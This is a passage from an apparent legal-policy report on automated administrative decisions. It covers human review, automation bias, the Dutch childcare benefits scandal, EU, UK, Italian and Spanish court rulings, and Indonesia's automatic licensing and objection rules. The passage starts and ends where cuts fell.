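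Much then depends on where the mistake arose. If the ministry's specification for the subsidy portal required a check for earlier payments and the supplier left it out, the ministry has a fairly strong claim. If the specification omitted the check, the supplier delivered what the ministry ordered. The hardest case is a specification that only required a system built "in accordance with the subsidy rules". The supplier's programmers then had to interpret the law, which is the situation Citron worried about. The two sides can argue for years about whose mistake it was.

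The ministry may also have weakened its position by accepting the finished portal after a few tests. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at a fixed sum or the price of the work. If this contract capped it at a price of 5 billion rupiah, the ministry could recover at most a twentieth of the 100 billion it had lost.

People harmed by a system have no contract with its supplier. In Michigan, claimants brought a separate federal case against contractors that had worked on MiDAS, including FAST Enterprises, and against state officials, but the state paid the US$20 million *Bauserman* settlement. An Indonesian company might try an ordinary civil claim for an unlawful act, but would need to prove the supplier's fault and a causal link to the company's loss. The supplier could answer that it had no power to grant or refuse a licence and that Article 53(3) makes the decision the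 authority's own.

Before buying the system, the authority could require the supplier to list every legal rule the program applies, and have the authority's own lawyers approve the list. The contract could make the supplier liable for departures from the list and the authority liable for mistakes in it. When the portal paid 5,000 businesses twice, an auditor with such a list could have compared it with the program and found out within a day whether the ministry or the supplier had left out the check.

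## Whether human review corrects errors

An official can check a system's result before it takes effect (decision support) or reconsider it afterwards if someone asks (human review). An official who checks results beforehand can cover every case, but has no particular reason to doubt any of them. In human review, the official has a complaint to work from but usually sees only the cases that people complain about.

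### What a reviewer needs

The system refused the nurse a parking permit because the population register lists her at her parents' address. If she asks for review, the official needs the authority to depart from the register, time to read her letter, and information about the rule the system applied. The official also needs a reason to disagree, which a manager removes by counting every changed decision as a staff error or telling staff to treat the register as conclusive.

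An official who checks 300 warehouse applications in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each. If comparing a fire-safety certificate with the issuer's register takes five minutes, doing so for all 300 would take 25 hours, so the official has to skip most of the comparisons.

Green sorted the 41 policies in his survey by the role they give people. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, and most of those let people ask for human intervention afterwards. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it. Green objects that review on request puts the burden on people already harmed by a decision, many of whom don't know about the right or lack the means to use it.

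Green also argues that people who override an algorithm often make the result worse. Suppose a system decides 10,000 applications and gets 200 wrong. Officials check them all, catch 60 percent of the wrong results and mistakenly overturn 3 percent of the correct ones. They correct 120 errors and add 294, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 374. If the system had got 2,000 wrong, the same officials would have reduced the errors to 1,040. Checking every case therefore helps most when the system is poor, but Green argues that an authority should improve such a system or stop using it.

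Officials who review decisions only on request see a different mix of cases. If 100 people complain about the better system and half of the complaints are justified, the same officials correct 30 errors and introduce only one or two, but 170 of the original 200 errors remain.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount information that contradicts it. An official may overlook an expired certificate because the system raised no alert, or refuse a company because the system flagged it, even though the valid certificate is in the file.

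Green cites research showing that London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges in several places made the opposite mistake, frequently overriding an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Experiments on public decision-making have had more mixed results. *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three from the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The 605 participants in the first experiment were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants,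 had the same result, but participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype, such as a low prediction for a teacher from an ethnic minority. This is called selective adherence.

The third experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. The experiments do not prove that people check algorithms well, because someone who defers equally to an algorithm and an expert shows no automation bias on this measure.

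Some evidence from real cases is also encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A software fault had given some families the wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, probably because they had other information about the family. The paper also cites earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks may increase reliance on a system, while having to answer to others reduces it.

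The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. Many offices also make correction more work by letting officials approve a recommendation with one click but requiring written reasons if they depart from it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that for the most serious decisions, officials should have to justify the outcome in their own words whether or not they agree with the system.

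That would help less if a language model wrote the justification. The safety report also describes a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in their texts and in their own views. The study did not involve officials, but an official who edits a chatbot's draft refusal could be affected in the same way before opening the file.

The evidence conflicts on whether training reduces automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found respondents from the United States Military Academy less susceptible to it than the general public, and recommends training in decision-making and AI. But people at a military academy differ from the public in many ways besides training, and Green cites earlier studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

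Authorities can at least look for signs that officials are not checking the system's recommendations. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests auditing how fast officials approve recommendations and how often they reject them. An official who approves a file every four seconds has not read it. The rejection rate is harder to interpret, because an official who never overrides a very accurate system may be doing the job properly. Adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many the official finds would be a better test.

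### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to score childcare benefit claims, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why a claim had scored high. The model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which made some foreign parents more likely to have their claims examined.

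The officials could have cleared a family but had little reason to, because a high score suggested that something was wrong with the claim. Without the reasons for the score, an official couldn't see that the parents' nationality had contributed to it, and could only search the file for faults. Someone who looks long enough will find a fault in most such files, such as a missing signature or a payment to the childminder without a receipt.

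Such faults were expensive for parents because the tax administration interpreted the law as requiring them to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not account for even a small part of their costs. A family that had received €15,000 and lacked proof of a €500 payment could owe the full €15,000. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

Parents caught up in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal often waited a long time for a response to their complaints. In 2017 the National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 families and criticised the tax administration for stopping their benefits without enough evidence and for delays in handling their objections. Tens of thousands of parents eventually qualified for compensation, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

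The model was only part of the cause. Fraud teams also pursued whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and people had chosen the harsh repayment rule. An official who knew why the model had selected a family might have dropped a weak case, but could not have reduced a €15,000 demand to €500 while that rule applied.

### When a score is the decision

An authority whose staff use an automated score can argue that the staff make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

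The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was also concerned that the person would otherwise have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender usually cannot explain the score and the agency would have no duty under Article 22 if it were not treated as making the decision.

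The same reasoning could apply between two public bodies. Suppose the fire service's software rates the premises of individual traders, and licensing officials refuse almost everyone with a red rating. The rating could then count as the decision, even though an official signs each refusal, and the fire service would owe those traders the safeguards in Article 22.

The Court did not set a percentage. An official who reads every file and agrees with 95 percent of the ratings may rely on them less than one who follows 80 percent without reading anything. It is also uncertain how the ruling would apply to a system like the Dutch risk model, whose scores led to an examination rather than directly to a refusal. That would depend on how often families with a high score lost their benefits and how much the score contributed to that loss.

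### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

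If a significant decision is solely automated, the authority must inform the person, let them comment, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the decision. These duties do not apply if an official was meaningfully involved. Meaningful human review before a decision can therefore remove a person's right to human intervention afterwards. However, LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, points out that other law will often still require some human review.

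The Act does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, proposes criteria in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under these criteria, a person should assess each decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome. They should also be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and the organisation should record what they did.

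Occasional spot checks do not meet these criteria, because some people's cases are never checked. Utrecht's random checks of parking permits would fail for this reason. Designing the system does not count either, since the designers finish before any individual case exists. Entering data that the system then uses to decide also does not count.

The draft guidance is less helpful for simple rule-based systems. The ICO says that a system applying a rule set by a person may not be making a decision, and gives the example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. On that view, a program that refuses a parking permit to everyone under 18 might need none of the safeguards, because a person made the decision when writing the rule. Yet the same guidance lists refusing a permit among the decisions with legal effects. The distinction matters because fixed rules can also be wrong. Robodebt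 used a simple formula, and the people who received false debts needed review as much as anyone given a bad score by a statistical model.

Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the reform removes people's right not to have significant decisions about them made by computers alone, except when those decisions use specially protected data, such as health records. This probably changes more for companies than for public authorities, which could already automate a decision if legislation authorised it. Still, the law now relies more on people asking for review afterwards. If parliament approves, a minister can also make regulations specifying that certain kinds of human involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

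The police must sometimes review an automated decision even if nobody has asked them to. If telling a suspect about the decision would harm an investigation, the police may withhold that information and the other safeguards, but they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This protects people who don't know they have anything to complain about, and a legislature could extend the rule to decisions about benefits or permits.

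Organisations do not always recognise when their own decisions are automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* adds that many employers had described their tools as decision support, but often no one was meaningfully involved. A public authority could easily make the same mistake as these employers. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the ICO's final guidance was due later in 2026 and will inform a statutory code of practice.

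### How many people ask, and how many win

Official figures on human review of automated decisions are scarce. Authorities usually count objections of every kind together. German finance ministry statistics, for example, have shown for years that roughly two thirds of tax objections succeed, but they do not separate automated assessments from those an official made. Many taxpayers also win because they submit documents missing from the original return, so the success rate does not measure the system's errors.

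Michigan's reversal of most of its automated fraud findings is better evidence of errors than reversals made on request, because the unemployment agency reviewed cases without waiting for people to ask. Reviewing only the cases of people who complained would have missed everyone who had not seen the agency's questionnaire or had given up.

Most recipients of letters in the Robodebt pilots never made contact, which gives some idea of how many people do not challenge a decision. The evidence is imperfect because making contact is not the same as asking for a review, and some of the letters went to old addresses. But people facing a debt have a strong reason to respond, so the share who challenge a refused parking permit may well be lower.

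A low number of complaints is poor evidence that a system works. To show that it does, an authority would need to publish how many decisions the system made, how many people asked for review, how many results changed, and how many errors a random sample of unchallenged cases contained. Norway's pension fund for seafarers already publishes the result of its spot checks. The sample is particularly important under Indonesia's Article 53(3), which covers only approvals, because a company that wrongly receives a licence has no reason to complain.

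### Indonesia's right to object

Article 10 of Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law (Law 27 of 2022) lets individuals object to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal consequences or affects them significantly. Companies don't have this right, but someone who runs a food stall in her own name might, because her business licence application contains her personal data.

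Article 15 excludes several fields from this right, including national defence, law enforcement and the public interest in running the state. The official explanation, in the bill published by Indonesia's House of Representatives (DPR, 2022), lists population records, social security, taxation, customs and electronically integrated business licensing as examples of that public interest. The last example describes OSS almost exactly, so the stall owner probably has no right under Article 10 to object to a decision by OSS. The other examples cover many of the decisions that governments elsewhere have automated.

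Article 15 could be read more narrowly, but this would be hard to argue because the explanation names business licensing without qualification. The argument is that Article 15 allows the exceptions only for carrying out a statute, so an authority must identify a statute that makes it necessary to exclude objections. On this reading, Article 53(3) may not be enough, because it authorises automated licensing but does not mention objections, and an official could let the stall owner object without preventing the system from granting anyone else's licence.

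President Prabowo Subianto signed Indonesia's implementing rules, Government Regulation 33 of 2026, on 16 July. PPC Land's *Data controllers face 2% revenue fines under Indonesia's new data rules* describes the regulation's provisions on automated decisions. Under Article 94, an organisation must have a procedure for objections and explain the technology and its consequences. If it accepts an objection, it must offer an alternative that involves human intervention or does not rely on automated processing. Article 95 allows it to refuse an objection only if the decision has no legal or significant effect, the system is very accurate, and the system has measures to prevent harm.

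These rights are fairly strong as written, since a high accuracy rate alone would not justify refusing an objection to a decision with legal effects. However, PPC Land reports a 72-hour deadline for nine duties, and the objection provisions are not among them. It also mentions no requirement that the person who intervenes have the time, information and authority to change the result.

The regulation's official explanation gives two examples of decisions with legal effects, refusing a visa and withdrawing social benefits. This suggests its drafters expected the right to cover some government decisions, although the law's own explanation lists social security as an exception. A government regulation ranks below a statute and cannot remove the exception, so a court would have to decide how far the exception extends.

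Sanctions for breaking Indonesia's data protection regulation begin on 16 January 2027, according to Assegaf Hamzah & Partners' *PDP Law Updates* (2026). On 2 September, the law firm noted that the text was circulating among lawyers but had not appeared on the State Secretariat's website. Kurniawan reported the same day, in *Indonesia sets detailed data protection rules, but enforcement gaps remain* (2026), that the data protection authority that is supposed to enforce the regulation did not exist.

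Even without the exception, Article 10 would be a poor fit for Article 53(3). A stall owner who receives a licence has nothing to object to. If the online form wrongly blocks an owner's application, she would first have to establish that blocking it is a decision. That might be easier if she could show that the form had compared her data with a rule and prevented her from continuing.

Companies as well as individuals can use the general objection procedure in the Government Administration Law. They have 21 working days to object to a decision, and the body or official then has ten working days to respond. The law does not require a person to handle the objection. If the body or official misses the deadline, the objection counts as granted, so an applicant can win without anyone having read it.

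## Whether courts can review the decision

To review an automated decision, a court needs much the same things as in any other case. The law must allow the review, and the case needs a defendant who answers for the decision and a claimant whose interests the decision harms. The claimant has to sue within a time limit, so there must be a date from which the limit is counted. The court also needs reasons and evidence of how the system reached its result, or it can't tell whether the decision was lawful.

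Indonesia's 2020 reform took away the State Administrative Court's power to confirm deemed approvals. The court has a separate power to annul unlawful decisions, which probably still covers decisions that an electronic system makes. Aditya and Al-Fatih overstate the reform's effect when they describe it as a loss of judicial control over administrative decisions.

### Deemed approvals and the circulars of 2021

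Under the 2014 text, the court had 21 working days to rule on whether an application counted as granted, and there was no ordinary appeal. Besides checking whether the deadline had passed, the judges could turn down an application that did not meet the substantive requirements. Dani (2023), in *Irregularity Protection of Citizens’ Constitutional Rights to the Administrative Silence*, values this examination because an official and an unqualified applicant could otherwise agree to leave the application unanswered so that it would count as granted. Dani works at the State Administrative Court in Serang.

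The Job Creation Law dropped the paragraphs about the court, and by March 2021 two courts had disagreed about whether they could still hear cases on deemed approvals. *Ambivalensi Penanganan Fiktif Positif Pasca Berlakunya Undang-Undang Nomor 11 Tahun 2020* (Umar, 2023) compares their rulings. In January the court in Surabaya confirmed a deemed approval. It relied on Article 185(b) of the Job Creation Law, which keeps older implementing regulations in force unless they conflict with the new law. The Supreme Court's Regulation 8 of 2017 set out the procedure for deemed approvals, so the Surabaya judges thought they could still use it. In March the court in Kendari declined to hear a similar case. It held that a court's jurisdiction must come from a statute, and that the statute no longer gave it jurisdiction over these cases.

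Umar agrees with the court in Kendari, which seems right. Regulation 8 only explained how to use a power granted by the 2014 statute, so it could not preserve that power after the legislature removed it. The court in Palu even cited Article 185(b) for the opposite result, reasoning that the regulation conflicted with the new law and no longer applied.

In 2021 the directorate general that administers the military and state administrative courts added to the confusion by issuing Circular 2. It told courts to keep accepting these cases, since a court may not refuse a case because the law is missing or unclear. (Umar calls it Supreme Court Circular 1 of 2021, but the courts in Semarang and Jakarta cite it as the directorate's Circular 2.)

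Aditya and Al-Fatih read the circular as instructing courts to examine and decide the cases. The Jakarta court thought it covered only registration, so a clerk would register the case and the judges could then find that they had no jurisdiction. The circular's title, which refers to handling the registration of cases, supports the court's interpretation. Under it, applicants could file a case that the court was almost certain to dismiss.

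Dani found at least 56 deemed-approval cases registered in 2021. The courts decided 23 of them on the merits, granting 16 and rejecting seven. They declined jurisdiction in 20 and dismissed seven on other formal grounds, and the applicants withdrew the remaining six. Whether an applicant got a ruling on the merits therefore depended a good deal on which judges heard the case.

The Supreme Court settled the matter on 28 December 2021, stating in Circular 5 of 2021 that State Administrative Courts had lost jurisdiction over deemed approvals when the Job Creation Law was enacted. The Surabaya ruling is final, however, so the applicant in that case kept a confirmation that later applicants could not obtain.

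Those later applicants cannot easily fall back on the older rule either, a provision of the 1986 court statute that treats silence as refusal. The legislature never repealed it, as Dani points out, but the Supreme Court set it aside in 2017 in favour of the newer law. Dani also thinks a claimant cannot sue over silence as an unlawful government action, because the Government Administration Law treats such actions as a separate kind of dispute. An applicant who hears nothing therefore has no refusal to challenge and cannot ask a court to confirm the approval.

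### The constitutional challenge

In January 2022 an advocate, a researcher and a student asked the Constitutional Court to restore the lost power. The advocate, Viktor Santoso Tandiasa, had a client whose application to the law ministry had gone unanswered in 2021. The petition asked the Court to read the words "through the Court" into Article 53(4), the rule on silence. As evidence that applicants had no court to turn to, it quoted four rulings, from Palu, Semarang, Jakarta and Palembang, in which judges had declined jurisdiction. Mahkamah Konstitusi's *Putusan Nomor 10/PUU-XX/2022* (2022) reproduces them.

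The Court declared the petition inadmissible on 29 March 2022. According to DPR RI's *Info Judicial Review* (2022), it found that any harm had fallen on Tandiasa's client, who had authorised him to approach the ministry and the State Administrative Court, but not the Constitutional Court. The Court also found that the researcher and the student had suffered no specific, actual harm. Even if the petitioners had standing, their petition would have been too early, because the legislature still had time to repair the Job Creation Law.

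The Court also rejected the argument that the reform had left a legal vacuum. It reasoned that Article 53(5) provided for a presidential regulation, and that the Constitutional Court could not assess whether the president had failed to issue one or had issued an unlawful one. This is correct, since the Court reviews statutes, but an applicant still can't enforce an approval under a regulation that does not exist.

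The Constitutional Court never compared Article 53 with the constitution, so a better-placed petitioner could still ask it to. DPR RI nevertheless concludes that the Court's ruling means the article is compatible with the constitution. The objection that a challenge is premature no longer applies, because Law 6 of 2023 replaced the 2020 law. *Kekosongan Hukum dalam Hal Mengadili Permohonan Keputusan Tata Usaha Negara Fiktif Positif* (Alandi and Mayasari, 2024) finds the same gap in the new law and proposes a new institution to confirm approvals if the government does not fill the gap another way. The Court does not appear to have ruled on Article 53 again.

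The 2022 petition did not challenge Article 53(3). It described people who apply electronically as better off because the system answers them at once. It also assumed that the system would refuse applications that did not meet the requirements, although Article 53(3) provides only for approvals. The Court has therefore not considered whether an electronic system may establish a decision.

### The ordinary power to annul

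The Jakarta court declined to confirm a deemed approval but said it could still resolve disputes about how authorities carried out the new rules, if those disputes fell within its ordinary jurisdiction. That jurisdiction comes from the 1986 court statute and the Government Administration Law. A person or company whose interests a decision has harmed can ask the court to annul the decision for breaching legislation or the general principles of good administration.

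The 1986 statute defines a reviewable decision as a written determination by a government body or official that is concrete, individual and final, and has legal consequences. A licence for one named company to run one warehouse easily meets most of this definition, but it is less clear that the licence comes from a body or official. Without special legislation, a court that followed *Pintarich* might find that there was no decision, but Article 53(3) attributes the licence to the competent authority. An authority that relies on this attribution to make its licences valid can hardly deny it when it is sued.

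The electronic form of a decision should not prevent a court from reviewing it. Fathin and Erliyana (2021), in *Keputusan Elektronis Pada Layanan Perizinan Pendirian Perguruan Tinggi Swasta*, describe a dispute about an electronic decision on a licence to found a private university. The higher education ministry maintained that it could not carry out a Jakarta appeal court's judgment and took the case to the Supreme Court, which annulled the judgment in case 521/K/TUN/2018. Fathin and Erliyana explain that the appeal judges had assessed the case wrongly and granted more than the claimant had asked for. The case is a useful precedent for decisions in electronic form, but it predates Article 53(3) by two years, so it does not settle how a court would treat a decision that no official made.

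A company is in a weaker position if the online form blocked its application. The error message is in writing, but it is doubtful whether it is final, since the company can try again. The authority would also argue that it never received an application. The company could instead argue that blocking the form was an unlawful government action, which the State Administrative Court has jurisdiction to hear under Supreme Court Regulation 2 of 2019. Dani's objection to treating silence as such an action may not apply, because it concerns authorities that ignore an application, whereas the form prevented the company from applying.

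The defendant is the body or official whose power was used to make the decision, such as the mayor, even if a ministry runs the portal. The court can annul a licence issued under the mayor's power, but its judgment against the mayor would not oblige the ministry to correct the form, so the next company could receive a licence with the same defect.

An applicant can easily establish standing. A company that asked for 5,000 square metres of storage and received 500 has an obvious interest in the decision. Standing is harder to establish for people who never applied.

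Amalia (2025) writes in *Pengujian Keputusan Administrasi Digital dalam Sengketa Tata Usaha Negara* that someone harmed by an electronic decision can sue directly. Since Supreme Court Regulation 6 of 2018, however, claimants have had to use the objection procedure first. If the objection fails, the claimant has 90 days from receiving the result to sue. If it succeeds only because the authority ignored it, the official must issue a matching decision within five working days. Dani notes that there is no procedure to force the official to do so, although the claimant can still sue.

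These periods need a starting date, which an electronic system should provide more reliably than the post. The portal can record when it placed the licence in the company's account and when someone first opened it, but those dates may be weeks apart. If the objection period starts when the licence enters the account, a company that checks its account once a month could miss the deadline before reading the document. A court could protect the company by treating the first opening as receipt, but then a company could delay the deadline by never logging in.

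### Reasons under Article 55

Article 55 of the Government Administration Law requires authorities to state the legal, sociological and philosophical considerations behind each decision, unless a detailed explanation accompanies it.

An electronic system can easily cite the licensing rule and list the requirements that the company met. The philosophical considerations that might support a warehouse licence are harder to imagine. Programmers could add a standard paragraph about economic development and public order, but it would be the same in every licence, so a judge would learn nothing from it about the warehouse in question.

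The exception for a detailed explanation is more promising. The system could list each requirement, the data it used, where the data came from and which version of the rule was in force. In the warehouse case, such a list might show that the company uploaded a file under "fire-safety certificate" and that the system never compared it with the issuer's register. A judge could see the problem without any technical knowledge.

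The article does not define "detailed". The phrase "all requirements met" should not be enough, because it only repeats the condition in Article 53(3), but an authority may claim that it is. If a court annulled every licence with a poor explanation, however, companies would lose their licences because of a fault in the portal. It would be more sensible for the court to first order the authority to supply the missing explanation during the case, and to annul the licence if it can't.

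### Proving what happened

A dispute may begin over whether the document is genuine. Under the 2008 law on electronic information and transactions, electronic documents are valid evidence. Amalia, who works at a district court in Lampung, writes that a party can prove authenticity with evidence such as the digital signature, the system's logs and the audit trail (a record of who did what, and when). Judges often struggle to verify digital signatures without forensic tools. Amalia proposes using a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter.

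This would help if the company's copy allowed 5,000 square metres of storage and the authority's database allowed only 500. It would not help with the missing fire-safety certificate. A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the licence since the system issued it, but a licence can be authentic even if someone left out a requirement.

Indonesian judges already have fairly strong powers to deal with errors of that kind. Under Article 107 of the 1986 court statute, they decide what the parties must prove and who bears the burden of proof. Under Article 85, they can order officials, including those who are not defendants, to hand over documents and explain them. A judge hearing a case against the mayor could therefore order the ministry to produce the list of requirements that the portal used on the day of the decision. If the ministry had not kept the list, the judge could put the burden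 of proof on the authority, since the claimant never had access to the records.

To use these powers, a judge must know which records to ask for. The drafters in 1986 were thinking of letters and files. Courts in Italy and Spain and the EU's Court of Justice have had to decide what an authority or company must disclose about a program.

### Italy's teachers

A school reform in 2015 led Italy to hire tens of thousands of teachers, and the education ministry used a computer program to assign them to posts. Some teachers received posts far from home, or in types of school where they had never taught, while lower-ranked colleagues received posts that the higher-ranked teachers would have preferred. The ministry gave no explanation that would have let teachers check the result.

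The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of these teachers in judgment 2270 of April 2019. It did not object to using software for a large, standardised procedure, and thought software could make decisions faster and more impartial. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule that people had written in mathematical form, so the rule had to be knowable to the people affected and to the judge. They had to be able to find out who had created the algorithm, how they had developed it, how it reached decisions, what priorities it applied and what data it used.

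The court held that the impossibility of understanding how the program had assigned the posts was enough on its own to make the procedure unlawful. The teachers therefore did not have to prove that the program had misapplied the ranking, which they could hardly have done without knowing how it worked.

In judgment 8472 of December 2019, about the same reform, the Council of State set out three principles based largely on European data protection law. People must be able to know that an authority uses an algorithm and to obtain meaningful information about its logic. The algorithm must not be the sole basis of the decision, so a person must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. The authority must also prevent discrimination, for example by correcting inaccurate data. The court saw no reason to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion, which puts Italy closer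 to Spain than to Germany.

Article 53(3) would be hardest to reconcile with the rule that an algorithm must not be the sole basis for a decision. If the rule requires a person to check each licence before it is issued, it excludes automated decisions altogether. If the rule requires only that an official can change the licence afterwards, Indonesia's objection procedure might satisfy it, provided a person handles the objection.

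### Spain's BOSCO ruling

The Spanish case concerns BOSCO, a government program that electricity suppliers use to check whether a household qualifies for a discount on its bill. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for transparent government, asked for the program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. Spain's transparency council gave Civio access to other material, such as the technical specification, but not to the code, and two courts upheld the refusal.

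On 11 September 2025, in judgment 1119/2025, the Supreme Court ordered the government to let Civio see the code. The government had objected on grounds of intellectual property and security, since an attacker might use the code to break into a system connected to personal data. The court did not consider either interest absolute. The program applied public rules to people's claims for support, so the public had a strong interest in checking it. The court also thought that outside scrutiny could make software safer by exposing weaknesses and encouraging authorities to design their programs carefully.

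Civio did not need to show that BOSCO had refused it anything, because the case concerned access to information. This helps when each person has lost only a small discount and has little reason to spend years in court. But the ruling did not give anyone the discount, so a household that BOSCO had wrongly refused would still have to challenge its own refusal.

### The right to an explanation

Case C-203/22 began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

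The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

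This kind of explanation suits simple government decisions well. A city that refused the nurse a parking permit could tell her that she would have received one if the population register had listed her at her address in the street. She would know at once what to dispute. The permit system's source code would give her much more information but would probably help her less.

The ruling concerns a GDPR right to information about automated decisions, so it applies to public authorities in the EU as well as companies. Neither the ruling nor Article 22 helps the warehouse company, which would have to rely on administrative law and rules about access to public documents.

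### Trade secrets, security and judges who can't read code

In judgment 8472, the Italian Council of State held that companies which put their software at the service of public power accept the transparency that comes with it. It gave little weight to the objection that competitors could copy a supplier's program if a court opened it to inspection. This is reasonable when the supplier knows the rule before signing the contract. An authority that has already promised confidentiality may face a claim from its supplier, so authorities should settle a court's access to a program before buying it.

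The EU's Court of Justice was more cautious in CK's case. It held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded the right of access where it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court did not allow a national rule to decide the outcome in advance. The drawback is that the person may have to trust a judge's assessment of material that only the judge and the company have seen.

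The security objection is stronger for some parts of a system than for others. Passwords and encryption keys should stay secret. Rules for selecting suspicious cases are also sensitive, because people could adjust their applications to avoid being selected. German tax law forbids publishing details of the risk management system if this could endanger the equal and lawful collection of tax. But a company applying for a warehouse licence is supposed to know the requirements and meet them. If an authority refuses to publish those requirements for security reasons, it probably has another motive.

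Critics also point out that judges are not programmers. The Council of State addressed this in judgment 2270 by requiring the authority to supply an explanation of the legal rule behind the technical formula along with the formula itself. The judge can then compare that rule with the statute, which is ordinary legal work. But the authority writes the explanation itself. If it mistakenly believes that the portal checks the fire-safety certificate against a register, its explanation will describe a check that never takes place.

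An independent expert could discover this, just as courts use experts in disputes about collapsed buildings or medical treatment. But the owner of a small food stall may not be able to pay for one. A court-appointed expert would be fairer, particularly if the court could use the same report in every case about the same program.

### What source code leaves out

Source code alone often can't prove that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose the licensing program contains the instruction "approve if the fire service's register lists the certificate as valid". An expert who reads the code will find nothing wrong with it. But if the register still lists as valid a certificate that expired in March, the company will receive an unlawful licence in April, and the error will be visible only in the register's data.

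The code that an authority hands over in a lawsuit may also differ from the code that decided the case a year earlier, because programmers constantly change working systems. Many programs keep their requirements in a separate table, so an administrator could delete the fire-safety certificate from it without changing the code.

| Record | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Source code in use on the day | The program adds a condition that the law does not contain, or leaves one out |
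| Table of requirements in force on the day | An administrator removed or changed a requirement |
| Data the system received | A register listed an expired certificate as valid |
| Log of the individual case | The system skipped a check because another agency's register was offline |
| Instructions and form that the applicant saw | The applicant misunderstood a question or could not enter a valid answer |

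A claimant can sometimes show that a decision was wrong without seeing the code. Years before the Spanish ruling, Civio reported, based on technical documentation and test results, that BOSCO turned away some people who qualified for the discount. In Robodebt, a student with her payslips needed only the averaging formula to show that she owed nothing. The code is more useful for tracing the source of an error and finding out how many other people it affected.

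A judge could also order the ministry to re-enter the warehouse company's application, without the fire-safety certificate, in a copy of the portal as it was on the day of the decision. If the copy still issued a licence, the claimant would have proved the error without anyone reading the code. This test works only if the ministry has kept that version of the portal, the table of requirements and the data.

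## Automatic approvals and the people they affect

People who received a false Robodebt notice had a strong reason to dispute it, even if many never managed to. A company that wrongly receives a licence under Article 53(3) already has what it asked for. It may not know about the mistake, and if it does, it could lose the licence by reporting it. When OSS licenses a warehouse that has no fire-safety certificate, the people who work in the building and the families next door bear the risk. A competitor that paid for sprinklers and an inspection is also at a disadvantage, because its costs are higher than those of a company that paid for neither.

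Such errors also get harder to correct as time passes. An agency can cancel a false debt years later and refund the money with interest, but by the time a neighbour learns about the warehouse, the company may have built it, borrowed against it and hired thirty people. Annulling the licence would then hurt people who did nothing wrong. Annulment also cannot restore a forest that a company felled under an unlawful licence.

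### Four levels of risk

Indonesia's current licensing rules are in Government Regulation 28, Presiden Republik Indonesia's *Peraturan Pemerintah Republik Indonesia Nomor 28 Tahun 2025* (2025). The regulation took full effect on 5 October 2025, according to VOI's *Government Issues PP 28/2025, Reorganizes Business Licensing System* (2025). It sorts businesses into four levels by the danger they pose to health, safety, the environment and natural resources.

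| Risk level | What the business needs | Check before it opens | If the authority is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Business number | OSS checks the registration data | No authority has to answer |
| Medium-low | Business number and standard certificate | The business promises to meet the standards | No authority has to answer |
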